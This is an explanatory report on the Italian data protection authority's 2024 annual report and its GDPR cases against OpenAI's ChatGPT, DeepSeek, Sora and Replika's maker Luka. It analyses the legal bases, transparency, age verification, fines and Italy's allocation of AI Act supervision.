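# The Italian data protection authority's 2024 annual report and its cases against OpenAI, DeepSeek and Replika

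## What the annual report is and what it says about AI companies

The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali is Italy's data protection authority, an independent public body that supervises how companies and public offices use information about identifiable people. Italians usually call it Garante Privacy or the Garante. It mainly applies the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and it reports to Parliament on its work every year.

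The Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, presented the report on 2024 in July 2025. It is often grouped with four cases against AI services: a €15 million fine on OpenAI over the chatbot ChatGPT, an order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, an inquiry into OpenAI's video generator Sora, and a €5 million fine on Luka Inc., the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika. The Court of Rome annulled the OpenAI fine on 18 March 2026 for lack of jurisdiction. The other three cases are less closely linked to the report than this grouping implies, and two of them date from 2025.

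### The legal terms

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the person or company that decides why and how to use personal data. For a chatbot, this is normally the company that runs the service. Each use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. These include the consent of the person whose data is used, the performance of a contract with that person, and a legitimate interest of the controller that the person's rights do not outweigh. Without a legal basis, the use is unlawful even if the company otherwise handles the data carefully.

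Article 58(2) lists the corrective powers of a national authority. The authority can warn a controller that a planned use of data would probably break the rules, reprimand it for a use that already has, or order it to change its practice. Under letter (f), it can impose a limitation of processing, which restricts or forbids a use of data. It can also fine the controller up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches.

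Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2024* (2025) describes a November 2024 decision about an Italian company whose platform paid users for their data, to be used for profiling and advertising. The company cited its contract with users as the legal basis for using the data. The Garante rejected this because using the data was the object of the contract, not a means of performing it. It considered consent a more fitting basis, but doubted how free consent can be when money is on offer, especially for vulnerable people. Because the question was new, the Garante reprimanded the company instead of fining it, but banned all further use of the data acquired under those contracts.

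Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the authority of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment is the lead authority for the company's cross-border use of data. The other national authorities cooperate with it, and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which they all sit, settles disputes between them as a last resort. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and any national authority may act against it within that authority's territory. OpenAI's lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

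### Report, press summary and speech

Article 154(1)(e) of Italy's Privacy Code, a 2003 legislative decree, requires the Garante to report. This results in three texts each year, which are easy to confuse. The full report is more than 250 pages long and arranged by sector. The press summary is a few pages long and covers the interventions that the Garante wants journalists to notice. The president's speech is more political in tone. Parliament's edition for 2023 added to the confusion by printing the speech, *Regolare il futuro* (Stanzione, 2024), in the same document as the report.

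The Italian data protection authority presented its 2024 report to the Chamber of Deputies on Tuesday 15 July 2025. L'Indipendente's *Sempre più adolescenti puntano ai rapporti parasociali con l'IA* (2025) gives the date, and the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *2024 Annual Report of the Italian Data Protection Authority to Parliament* (2025) identifies the audience.

*Privacy watchdog*, an article by Carli and Gagliardi in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, gives the fullest account of the day. Stanzione defended European regulation as a check on the otherwise unlimited private power of platforms. Without it, he argued, platforms would end up defining people's freedoms and the exercise of democracy. On AI, he spoke of "intolerable dangers", especially for minors, whose relationship with new technology he called almost osmotic. He asked for the utmost rigour on age verification, the checks meant to keep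 children out of all or part of a service, and for an alliance of institutions and educators. L'Indipendente reported another of his worries, that young people increasingly form one-sided emotional bonds with commercial chatbots. Replika is such a chatbot, but Stanzione does not name it or any of the other three services in the passages that Carli and Gagliardi quote.

Carli and Gagliardi's article reports the OpenAI fine in a passage on the Garante's main interventions of the year. Several sentences in the passage, such as those on facial recognition and on morbid detail in crime reporting, match the Garante's press summaries for 2023 and 2025 almost word for word, so the passage is very probably based on the 2024 summary. The article does not mention DeepSeek, Sora or Replika.

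Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2023*, the press summary of 3 July 2024, mentions ChatGPT, Replika and Sora. Garante Privacy's *Relazione sull'attività 2025*, the press summary of 2 July 2026, opens its list of interventions with DeepSeek. It does not mention the OpenAI fine, but it includes ChatGPT among the tools whose users the Garante warned about deepfakes.

| Case | What the Garante did | 2023 summary | Carli and Gagliardi on the 2024 report | 2025 summary |
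|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Temporary block in 2023; fine in November 2024, annulled in March 2026 | The block | The fine | Neither |
| Sora | Inquiry opened in March 2024 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek | Order in January 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Replika | Stop in 2023; fine in 2025 | The stop | No | No |

The dates of the two best-known decisions are clear. Chiara (2025), a legal scholar at Bologna, dates the OpenAI decision to 2 November 2024 and the DeepSeek press release to 30 January 2025. The Garante opened its Sora inquiry in 2024 but included it in the summary for 2023. Its warning to Worldcoin, a project that offers cryptocurrency in exchange for iris scans, appears in both the 2023 summary and Carli and Gagliardi's account of 2024. Inclusion in a year's summary is therefore weak evidence that something happened that year. All four cases were public by 15 July 2025, which may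 be why they are grouped with the report on 2024.

### AI companies in the full report

In the introduction to the full report, the Garante says that AI pervades practically all its work. Examples include software to support family doctors, synthetic data for medical research and a public system that matches jobseekers with vacancies. Little of this concerns companies that build chatbots. Section 12.4, on AI systems, fills about a page and has three items.

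The first item is the Garante's continued work in an EDPB task force on generative AI. The text refers to services offered by "the controller" but does not name it. This is presumably OpenAI, since the 2023 press summary mentions the creation of the task force in its passage on ChatGPT.

On 27 November 2024, the Garante issued a warning to a publisher that, according to press reports, had agreed to pass its editorial content to the company behind a well-known conversational AI model. Newspaper archives contain a lot of personal data, some of it about people's health, politics or criminal records. The Garante warned that the deal could breach the GDPR's rules on sensitive data and data about convictions (Articles 9 and 10), the duty to inform the people concerned (Articles 13 and 14), and their rights to see, correct or object to the use of their data. It addressed the warning to the publisher,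 which held the archive, rather than to the AI company.

The third item takes the same approach. It is an information note of 20 May 2024 on web scraping, the automated mass collection of material from websites, in this case to train generative AI. The Garante had opened a fact-finding survey on the practice in December 2023. The note suggests measures that public and private operators of websites and platforms, as controllers of the personal data they publish, could take to keep scrapers out. It is advisory and places no new obligation on AI developers. Readers who start from the introduction may have trouble finding either text, because its cross-reference points to section 12.1, which deals with Meta's election reminders.

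The OpenAI fine does not appear in section 12.4, on AI systems, in the introduction, or in chapter 3, which covers the Garante's dealings with Parliament and government. It may appear elsewhere in the volume, which also has chapters on AI and data protection (16), litigation (20), international relations (21) and cross-border cases (22). A search for the company's name could miss it, because the Garante often describes companies in the report without naming them. The Garante announced the fine only in December 2024, together with an order to run a six-month information campaign (Garante Privacy, 2024). The editors may have left it out of section 12.4 because, by the time they assembled the volume, they thought of the case as litigation or a cross-border matter.

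By contrast, the Garante's report gives well over a page to a food delivery company. The authority began investigating in 2022, after news that the company had disconnected the account of a rider who died in a road accident during a delivery. About 36,000 riders were active on the platform at the end of 2022. One algorithm scored them on four parameters, and those with high scores could book shifts first. The best shifts were full by the time low scorers could book, so the score affected earnings. A second algorithm assigned the orders. Neither process had meaningful human involvement. Until August 2023, the app also passed riders' locations to third parties, even when it was not running. In November 2024 the Garante ordered the company to give riders access to a human who can overrule the system and to check the algorithms' accuracy periodically. It also banned the use of riders' facial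 recognition data. The Garante applied the GDPR in this case, as it did in those against the chatbots.

The space for AI has since grown. In Garante Privacy's *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026) the corresponding section runs from page 133 to page 137.

### The figures

The 2024 totals look like this beside those of the years before and after:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions of the board | 634 | 835 | 807 |
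| of which corrective or punitive | 394 | 468 | 506 |
| Inspections | 144 | 130 | 130 |
| Data breaches notified to the Garante | 2,037 | 2,204 | 2,415 |
| Fines collected | about €8 million | €24.4 million | over €37 million |

The English version of Carli and Gagliardi's article says both that the Garante collected the €24 million in the last row and that it levied that sum. The Garante's summaries for 2023 and 2025 use the Italian word for collected, *riscosse*, and ADVANT Nctm, who give the exact amount of €24,430,856.45, refer to payments.

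The €24.4 million counts fines collected in 2024, which can differ from the fines imposed that year. A fine may be paid in a later year, or never if a court annuls the decision. Article 166 of the Privacy Code also allows an offender to close a case by complying with the Garante's orders and paying half the fine within the time limit for an appeal, so even a prompt payment may be only half the amount announced. The €15 million fine against OpenAI was announced in December 2024 and then challenged in court, so it is very probably not part of the €24.4 million. Receipts tripled between 2023 and 2024, but this does not prove that the Garante became three times as severe, since a few large payments can change the total a great deal.

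### Who supervises AI in Italy

The Garante uses the report to argue that it should be Italy's market surveillance authority under the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets common rules for AI systems. Each member state must name authorities to check that AI systems on the market comply and to act against those that do not. The Garante proposed itself for this role in a letter to Parliament and the government on 22 March 2024, and it gives its reasons in Chapter 3 of the report. It says that the AI Act already reserves certain sensitive fields for data protection authorities, and that the Garante is independent and has years of experience with automated decisions about people. It adds that a single authority would spare companies duplicate procedures and conflicts over which authority is responsible.

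The government's AI bill took a different approach. In its opinion of 2 August 2024 on the draft, the Garante asked for less than it had in March. It wanted to be designated for the fields that Article 74(8) of the AI Act reserves, and to be recognised under Article 77 as one of the bodies that protect fundamental rights. It also asked for safeguards for minors, such as age verification. The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2025, and Stanzione gave evidence on it to the Chamber in May (*Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, 2025). In the introduction to the report, the Garante insists that its claim does not come from mere ambition for power, which suggests that it knew of this accusation.

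Parliament enacted the bill as Law 132 of 23 September 2025. Article 20 names two government agencies as the national authorities for AI, AgID, which is in charge of digital public services, and ACN, the cybersecurity agency. *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025) requires parental consent before a child under fourteen uses AI technologies. This again raises the question of age verification, because the rule only works if a service can tell how old its users are.

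The details were left to implementing decrees. The journalist Federica Meta (2026) reported in *AI, dal Cdm ok ai decreti* that the cabinet approved drafts of these in June 2026. Garante Privacy's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026), an opinion of 14 July, describes how the main draft divides responsibilities. ACN handles general market surveillance, AgID oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, and the financial regulators oversee high-risk systems in banking and credit. The Garante oversees only the fields listed in Article 74(8), which are high-risk systems for law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes.

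The Garante approved the draft on conditions. It wanted the power to issue guidelines in its own fields, a power the draft gave to the other authorities, and a place in the national AI testing programme whenever a project uses personal data. It also asked for clearer rules on how it would impose fines and on who is liable when it certifies a system. That month, Stanzione told the Chamber in *Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali* that the wider role would have simplified matters and cut administrative burdens. He also described a dramatic and growing mismatch between the Garante's tasks and its staff. This is a fair argument for more funding, but it weakens the case for the wider role, which would have brought far more work.

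The government adopted the final text as Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026, in force since 23 October according to Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act*. The dispute changes little for services like ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Sora and Replika, because a general chatbot or video generator does not in itself fall within the fields covered by Article 74(8). The Garante still has to rely on the GDPR when it acts against one.

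## Lawful use of personal data: the ChatGPT and Replika fines

Both fines followed emergency blocks in early 2023, and the Garante judged each company mainly by what it was doing on the day of the block. It fined OpenAI in decision no. 755, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), which it announced on 20 December 2024. The Court of Rome has since annulled that decision, as PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reported. The decision against Luka is *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The Garante found that both companies had not properly identified a legal basis, had told people too little and had done nothing to check users' ages. It did not decide in either case whether a company may train a model on personal data without consent.

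### The blocks of 2023

Replika lets users create a virtual companion and cast it as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On 2 February 2023, after press reports and its own checks, the Garante provisionally limited Luka's processing of the data of people in Italy, and Luka cut off access from the country. In June the Garante suspended the limitation on six conditions. These included showing an updated privacy notice before registration, installing an age gate (a page that asks for a date of birth and turns away anyone too young), and adding a cooling-off period to stop a rejected child from immediately trying again with a different date. In July Luka told the Garante that it had met all six.

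The Garante then blocked ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, ten days after a bug had shown some users the titles of other people's chats. Besides the bug, it was concerned about the privacy notice, the legal basis for training, false statements about real people and the lack of any age check. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the block on nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain its training to users and non-users and give them ways to object to it. It had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training and choose consent or legitimate interest instead. It also had to install an age gate, plan stronger age verification and run an information campaign. OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy.

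The Garante formally charged both companies in early 2024. OpenAI answered in writing and at a hearing. Luka never answered, so its side of the case comes from letters it wrote in 2023. In one, it claimed that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority the lead authority. But Luka named no Dutch company and provided no registration document, and its terms of service described it as a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. The Garante rejected the claim and went ahead with the case.

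### Legal basis

A controller must choose its legal basis before it starts using personal data, and tell people which one it chose. The Garante took this rule from 2019 EDPB guidelines. Under the accountability principle in Article 5(2) GDPR, the controller must also be able to prove that it complied.

The dispute with OpenAI was over its use of personal data for training. The company told the Garante that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It said it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needs such information to learn how language works and to understand users' questions. Its legal basis was legitimate interest for training and contract for providing the service.

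The Garante asked OpenAI to prove that it had made this choice by 30 November 2022, when it launched ChatGPT. OpenAI produced a data protection impact assessment, first drafted on 24 February 2023, and an undated assessment of its legitimate interest. It later said that it had finished the first draft of the legitimate interest assessment on the same day, which meant that both drafts came almost three months after the launch.

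OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had started as a free research preview, and that the GDPR began to apply only once people in the EU discovered it and used it as a service. The Garante disagreed, holding that the GDPR's application depends on the company's intention to offer a service, which OpenAI had shown by putting a free, easy-to-use product online for everyone. OpenAI also pointed to its privacy notice of 14 March 2023, which mentioned legitimate interests in developing its services. The Garante considered the notice too late and too vague.

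The Garante changed its position slightly between the charges and the decision. In the charges, it argued that OpenAI should have chosen a legal basis before collecting data from the web. In the decision, it dated the breach to ChatGPT's launch because it accepted that the GDPR had applied to OpenAI only from then. The finding therefore concerns what OpenAI had documented at launch, although the company had already trained the model.

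Luka's privacy notice listed three grounds for using data: that this was necessary for the service, that the user had consented, or that Luka was "otherwise authorized" by law. It did not link any of them to a particular use. The third is not a ground under the GDPR, which requires a legal obligation, not just an authorisation. The notice also did not mention the development of the language model.

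In May 2023 Luka told the Garante that it relied on contract as its legal basis for the conversations and on legitimate interest for developing the model. To develop the model, it took users' reactions to replies, their satisfaction ratings and snippets of conversation, removed names and contact details, and shuffled the snippets. Luka also claimed that it used no personal data for this purpose, which is hard to reconcile with its account because removing identifiers is itself a use of personal data. The Garante rejected Luka's evidence mainly because its impact assessment was undated and so could not prove that Luka had chosen its legal bases before the block. In that assessment, Luka had also cited legitimate interest without applying the test it requires.

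### A late legal basis and a missing one

The Garante established only that OpenAI failed to identify a legal basis in time, not that it had none. If legitimate interest can justify training a chatbot on public web pages, OpenAI had a valid basis available all along, and its fault was choosing it late and informing people poorly. Otherwise, no document would have made the training lawful, even one written on time.

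In the Replika case, the Garante held that Luka had cured its breach of Article 6 by rewriting its privacy notice in February 2024 to state the legal basis for each use. A new notice cannot create a legal basis where none exists, so the Garante must have treated the breach as a failure to identify the basis. In the case of the Italian platform that paid users for their data, by contrast, it rejected the legal basis itself and banned further use. Its final decision against OpenAI contains no such ban, nor does the published text of the Luka decision.

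The Garante did not fully separate the two faults. Article 6 requires that one of the six grounds apply, but it does not require the controller to record its choice. A late choice arguably breaches the duties of accountability and transparency but not Article 6, in which case the Garante went too far when it cited Article 6 against both companies and declared the processing unlawful. The best reply is that legitimate interest applies only if someone has weighed the company's interest against people's rights, and people can object only if they know about it. The Garante made a similar point about OpenAI when it said that launching without a formal legal basis or adequate information had made it impossible for people to exercise their rights. This explains why the fault is serious, but it is still procedural.

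The Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest can justify training. It had allowed OpenAI to choose that basis in April 2023, which suggests it did not rule out legitimate interest. In decision no. 755 it treated the question as part of a continuing infringement and sent the file to the Irish authority, which had become OpenAI's lead authority on 15 February 2024. It left the same question about Luka to a separate inquiry.

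The EDPB gave a general answer in its Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish authority had requested. Chiara dates its adoption to 17 December 2024, six weeks after the Garante took its decision and three days before it published it. In the EDPB's view, legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and using AI models, but only if the controller passes a three-step test:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative. One of the EDPB's examples is developing a conversational agent to assist users.
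2. The use of personal data must be necessary. If the company could reach the same goal with less personal data, or none, it fails this step.
3. The interest must not be outweighed by the rights and interests of the people concerned. Here it matters what they could reasonably expect, and the fact that their data was publicly available does not settle this. Safeguards such as excluding certain websites or letting people opt out can tip the balance in the company's favour.

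The third step would probably have been the hardest for OpenAI. The Garante said, when it assessed the gravity of the breaches, that non-users had practically no expectation of such a use. OpenAI could have pointed to its filtering of training data and its opt-outs, although it admitted that non-users had no opt-out until the Garante intervened.

The EDPB also said that when a company has trained a model unlawfully, national authorities must judge case by case whether later use of the model is unlawful too. If the model is anonymous, meaning that nobody can realistically extract personal data from it, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation. If the model is not anonymous, the lack of a legal basis for training could make its later use unlawful.

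### Transparency

Articles 12 and 13 GDPR require a controller to tell people, in clear and accessible language, what it does with their data, why, on what legal basis and for how long. On 30 March 2023, OpenAI's privacy notice was available only in English. New users could not read it before entering their data because of where OpenAI had placed the link. The notice covered only users' data and did not mention training on data from the web.

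OpenAI did list purposes for using personal data, such as improving its services and conducting research. The Garante thought nobody would understand from these phrases that their chats helped to train a language model. OpenAI answered that a pop-up had warned users since launch that its trainers might review their conversations, and that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and articles about its work since 2016. The Garante replied that such material can supplement a privacy notice but cannot replace it. It said ordinary people had no reason to look up OpenAI's research papers, especially if OpenAI had been, as it insisted, a research organisation that never expected a mass audience.

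This reasoning is convincing, especially for non-users. The choice of Article 13 is less convincing, because it covers data that a controller collects from the person concerned. Article 14 covers data from other sources and looks like the closer fit for data from web pages.

Luka's notice was also only in English. It gave no storage periods and did not separate the data used for conversations from the data used to develop the model. It suggested that the company transferred data from the EU to the United States and made automated decisions about users, which Luka said it did not do. It told children under 13 not to use Replika, a warning Luka said US law required, but did not make clear that the service was for adults only. By April 2025 Luka had corrected part of the notice, but the Garante still objected to the English-only text, the missing storage periods and the passage on transfers.

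### Age verification

The Garante derived the duty to verify age from Articles 24 and 25 of the GDPR, which require a controller to take suitable measures to comply and to build data protection into the design of its service. No article expressly requires age verification.

OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission for users under 18, but the company checked neither age nor permission until the block. It argued that ChatGPT was not aimed at children, and that neither Italian law nor the GDPR obliged it to verify ages. It also argued that Article 8, on children's consent to online services, applies only where consent is the legal basis. The Garante accepted the last point and dropped the charge under Article 8. But OpenAI's legal basis was a contract, and the Garante held that a company relying on a contract must be able to show that it is valid. OpenAI could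 not show this for teenagers without knowing whether a parent had agreed.

OpenAI later hired an outside company, Yoti, to verify the ages of Italian users through a selfie, an identity document or a small temporary charge to a credit card. Yoti passes only a session number and the result to OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the selfie method had an average error of 1.79 years, which is large for an age limit of 13.

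Luka's failure was more serious, because it offered Replika only to adults. According to the Garante, the company asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It had no way to exclude users who made clear that they were minors, and the chatbot could give them sexually explicit replies. Luka had claimed in 2023 that its mobile app already had an age gate before the block, and that it kept adult content behind a paywall. The Garante nevertheless found that Luka had no age check until 2 February 2023, and did not discuss the claim about the app in its findings. It also found that Luka had breached data minimisation, the rule that a controller may use only the data it needs, since a service for adults does not need data about children.

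The Garante tested Luka's later age check before issuing its decision, and found three flaws:

- A child who had signed up with a false date of birth could change it to the true one in the profile and keep using the service.
- The 24-hour cooling-off period did not work in a private browsing window. A rejected user could register straight away with a new email address, even one that did not exist.
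- The system asked users to confirm their age during a conversation only if they stated unambiguously that they were under 18. It missed other clear signs.

These are basic flaws, and Luka had assured the Garante almost two years earlier that the safeguards were in place.

### Breach notification

Under Article 33, a controller must report a personal data breach to the competent authority, within 72 hours where possible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Italian authority accused only OpenAI of breaking this rule. The bug of 20 March 2023 may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour window, including up to 440 people in Italy.

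OpenAI reported the breach to the Irish authority on 23 March, within the time limit, and informed the users a day later. It was about to set up an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the Irish authority would pass the report on. The Garante answered that OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time, so it could not use the one-stop shop and should have notified every national authority whose residents the breach affected. The Garante, however, rated this breach as minor.

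### The information campaign and the €15 million

One of the conditions the Garante set in April 2023 was a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI had to agree the content with the Garante in advance and launch the campaign by 15 May. On that day the newspaper La Repubblica ran an interview with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and OpenAI placed notices in La Repubblica and La Stampa. It also set up a web page and proposed an educational video. It had not agreed any of this with the Garante, which objected three days later. OpenAI then offered radio and television messages, but the Garante found the new plans below expectations. OpenAI said there had been a misunderstanding and that it had no marketing department. The Garante treated the episode as failure to comply with an order, a separate breach under Article 83(5)(e).

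The fine had three parts:

| Breach | Gravity according to the Garante | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, transparency and age verification | High | €9,000,000 |
| Unreported data breach | Low | €320,000 |
| Information campaign not carried out as ordered | High | €5,680,000 |

The Garante grouped the first three breaches because they arose from linked uses of data. The total fine for breaches linked in this way may not exceed the maximum for the most serious one, which in this case was the transparency breach. OpenAI's 2023 turnover was about €948 million, so the maximum for that breach was roughly €38 million. The whole fine came to 1.58% of turnover.

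OpenAI had asked for leniency, arguing that the breaches lasted only four months and brought it no economic benefit. The Garante replied that the breaches had ended only because it intervened, and that they had given the company a competitive advantage. It counted 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023 as affected, along with potentially everyone in the country who had information about them online. It treated the improved notice, the age gate and the limits on personal data in training as mitigating factors. Almost 38% of the fine was for the failed campaign and not for how OpenAI had used personal data, which is easy to miss when the case is described as a penalty for training.

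Chiara lists breaches of Article 8 and the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), but the Garante upheld neither charge. It considered the problem of false statements about people to be ongoing and referred it to Ireland. The decision also contains an error, as the final order mistakenly cites Article 32, on security, where the reasoning finds a breach of Article 33.

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a new campaign, this time for six months, explaining how ChatGPT works, how it collects data from users and non-users for training, and how people can object or have their data corrected or deleted. The Garante had to approve the content beforehand. According to Chiara, it had never before used its power to order such a campaign.

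### Luka's fine, appeal and training inquiry

The Garante's *AI* (2025), a press release of 19 May 2025, gives Luka's fine as €5 million. This sum can't be broken down as OpenAI's can, because the Garante removed the passages on the fine from the published decision. The Garante also gave Luka thirty days to correct its privacy notice and age check. Insurance Journal's *Italy's Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika's Developer $5.6 Million* (2025) carried a Reuters report that Replika did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

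Luka has appealed. In May 2026 the press release still carried a note that the appeal was pending, and no ruling appears to have come since.

The separate inquiry covers the whole life cycle of Replika's model, from development and training onwards. The Garante has asked Luka what kinds of data it used, how it assessed the risks, and whether it anonymised the data or replaced names with codes. The Garante could still rule in this inquiry on whether legitimate interest justifies training, since it does not accept that Luka has an establishment elsewhere in the EU.

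## Orders to stop and requests for information: DeepSeek and Sora

In January 2025 the Garante asked DeepSeek's makers for information and, two days later, ordered them to stop using the data of people in Italy. It had sent OpenAI similar questions about Sora in March 2024 but has never published an outcome. Neither case has led to a fine.

### Measures short of a fine

A request for information is the mildest of these measures. Article 58(1) GDPR lets an authority demand whatever information it needs for its work, even if it does not suspect a breach. Article 31 requires the company to cooperate.

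A warning about a planned use of data does not prohibit that use, but a company that ignores one will find it hard to claim ignorance later. In 2025 Garante Privacy warned an Italian start-up about a plug-in that uses AI to estimate employees' stress from their messages in the workplace chat programs Slack and Teams. Employees choose whether to use the plug-in.

A limitation of processing is binding and can be temporary or definitive. Article 58(2)(f) sets no separate conditions for either. Under the GDPR's preamble, any such measure should be proportionate, and the authority should hear the company first. Italy's Privacy Code also requires the Garante to notify a company of the alleged breaches before acting, unless notice would be incompatible with the nature and purpose of the measure.

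A provisional limitation applies while the Garante investigates, and the Garante can reconsider it at any time. It reconsidered its limitation on ChatGPT in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), after OpenAI had offered concrete changes, and continued its investigation. In 2025 it imposed a provisional limitation on a company in the British Virgin Islands that runs Clothoff, an app for making fake nude images of real people. A definitive limitation has no end date, and one would expect it at the end of a case, but the Garante imposed one on DeepSeek at the beginning.

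### DeepSeek, 28 to 30 January 2025

The DeepSeek case began with a complaint from Altroconsumo, a large Italian consumer organisation that had studied the chatbot's terms and how it worked, according to the lawyer D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. On 28 January 2025 the Garante wrote to the two companies that run the service, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence and Beijing DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence, and gave them 20 days to reply. According to the press release, Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025), it asked what personal data they collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, and whether they stored the data in China. It also asked what data they used to train the model. If they had scraped personal data from the web, they had to explain how they informed users and non-users.

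The companies replied on Wednesday that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them. Reuters' *Italy's privacy watchdog blocks Chinese AI app DeepSeek* (2025) confirms that the app was missing from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that day.

On Thursday the Garante checked for itself. The app was still missing from the stores, but the website was open. DeepSeek had restricted new registrations because of what it called "large-scale malicious attacks", and existing users could still log in. The Garante then adopted order no. 33, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), which took effect as soon as the companies received it. The order forbids them to use the personal data of people in Italy in connection with the DeepSeek service. It declares the following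 breaches:

| GDPR provision | Duty | What the Garante found |
|---|---|---|
| Article 31 | Cooperate with the authority | The reply did not explain the main uses of data |
| Articles 12, 13 and 14 | Inform people | The privacy policy was incomplete and only in English |
| Article 6 | Have a legal basis | The policy did not give a legal basis for each use |
| Chapter III | Respect people's rights over their data | The lack of information affected the exercise of these rights |
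| Article 32 | Keep data secure | The companies stored the data in China |
| Article 27 | Appoint a representative in the EU | They had not appointed one in writing |

The Garante gives each breach a sentence or two, and the order shows signs of haste. It dates the privacy policy to 5 December 2025, ten months after the order was issued, which is presumably a mistake for 2024.

The finding on China is the least developed. Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, but the Garante examined no measures and cited only the place of storage. Romano, in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation*, explains the likely concern: Chinese law gives the government wide access to data held by companies. She also points to the GDPR's rules on transfers to other countries. The European Commission has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so a transfer there needs other safeguards,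 such as standard contract clauses. The Garante did not cite the transfer rules, perhaps because the EDPB does not count it as a transfer when users give their data directly to a foreign company. Article 32 would then be the natural provision to use, but the Garante would still need to explain why storage in China was insecure.

The missing representative is a simpler matter, because Article 27 requires most foreign companies covered by the GDPR to appoint a contact in the EU for authorities and users. In July 2026 the Garante fined Character Technologies, the American company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, €158,000 for several breaches, including appointing its representative late.

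### How a definitive order can leave an inquiry open

The Garante opened an inquiry on the same day (Garante Privacy, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). In the order, it calls the limitation definitive but also describes it as an urgent measure pending the investigation. These descriptions are compatible if the limitation and the inquiry cover different things. The limitation rests on breaches that the Garante had already declared, using the privacy policy, the companies' reply and its own check of the website, so it does not need a later decision to confirm it. The inquiry can deal with what the Garante could not learn from those sources, such as how the companies trained the model. According to D'Ottavio, the Garante would also use it to assess how the data already collected affected people's rights. The Garante reserved the power to take further measures when the inquiry ends.

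D'Ottavio also reads the ban as lasting until the companies have clarified and fixed the problems. If so, the definitive limitation works much like a provisional one, except that it continues even if the Garante never finishes its inquiry.

It is not obvious why the Garante needed a definitive measure. A provisional one would have stopped the same uses of data on the same day, and the companies could have answered the allegations before the Garante declared any breach. They still had 18 days to respond to the original request, and the order does not mention any notice of charges. The Garante could fairly say that the companies had shown no intention of cooperating, since they denied that the law applied to them, but they had made that denial in reply to questions, not charges. The companies had 60 days to challenge the order in court.

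### Whether the GDPR applies to DeepSeek

Every breach in the table depends on the GDPR applying to two companies in China. The Garante's argument has four steps, the third of which it leaves largely unexplained:

1. Article 3(2)(a) applies the GDPR to a company outside the EU if its use of personal data relates to offering goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU.
2. DeepSeek was available to people in Italy, and people there used it.
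3. The companies were therefore offering them a service.
4. The companies used these people's data to provide that service, so the GDPR applied.

The third step does not follow from the second. According to the GDPR's preamble, it must be clear that a company intends to serve people in the EU, for example because it uses their language or currency. Their being able to open its website is not enough. Longo therefore goes too far in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* when he writes that European privacy law applies to any chatbot usable in Europe. The Garante considered it beyond doubt that DeepSeek offered its service in Italy, but the facts it relied on mostly concern whether people there could access it. The English-only privacy policy slightly helps the companies' case on this point.

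The app is better evidence, because the companies admitted that it had been in the Italian stores when they said they had removed it. Developers can choose the countries in which Apple and Google distribute their apps, so DeepSeek had either chosen Italy or accepted a default that included it. The app also remained in the stores of other EU countries, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*. The companies may have had no office, advertising or business plan for Italy, but Article 3(2) requires none of these. The Garante was probably right that the GDPR applied, at least to people who had signed up while the app was available. The case is weaker for someone who first found the website after the companies had withdrawn the app.

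OpenAI raised a similar objection in its appeal against the ChatGPT fine. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists among OpenAI's grounds that the Garante had misapplied Article 3(2)(a) and had not properly explained why the GDPR applied from the day of the launch. If a free public launch is enough to show a company's intention, as the Garante held in that case, the GDPR covers almost any chatbot on the open web.

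DeepSeek had no known EU establishment, so the one-stop shop did not apply and several authorities could act at once. Silicon UK reported that the Irish authority had sent DeepSeek similar questions and that the Dutch authority was opening an investigation.

The argument does not extend to people who run DeepSeek's model themselves. The company publishes its models for anyone to download, and a person who runs one on their own computer sends no conversations to China. DeepSeek does not use that person's data, so the argument's fourth step fails. The GDPR does not cover the person's own use if it is purely private. If an Italian business runs the model for its customers, the business is the controller and needs its own legal basis. The Garante had also asked about training, but its order contains no finding on whether DeepSeek lawfully used Italians' personal data to train the model.

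### What happened to the service

In the press release, the Garante announced that it had "blocked" DeepSeek. Legally, it had ordered two companies to stop using certain data. It had not ordered Apple, Google or internet providers to do anything, and the two companies had removed the app from the Italian stores before the order was issued.

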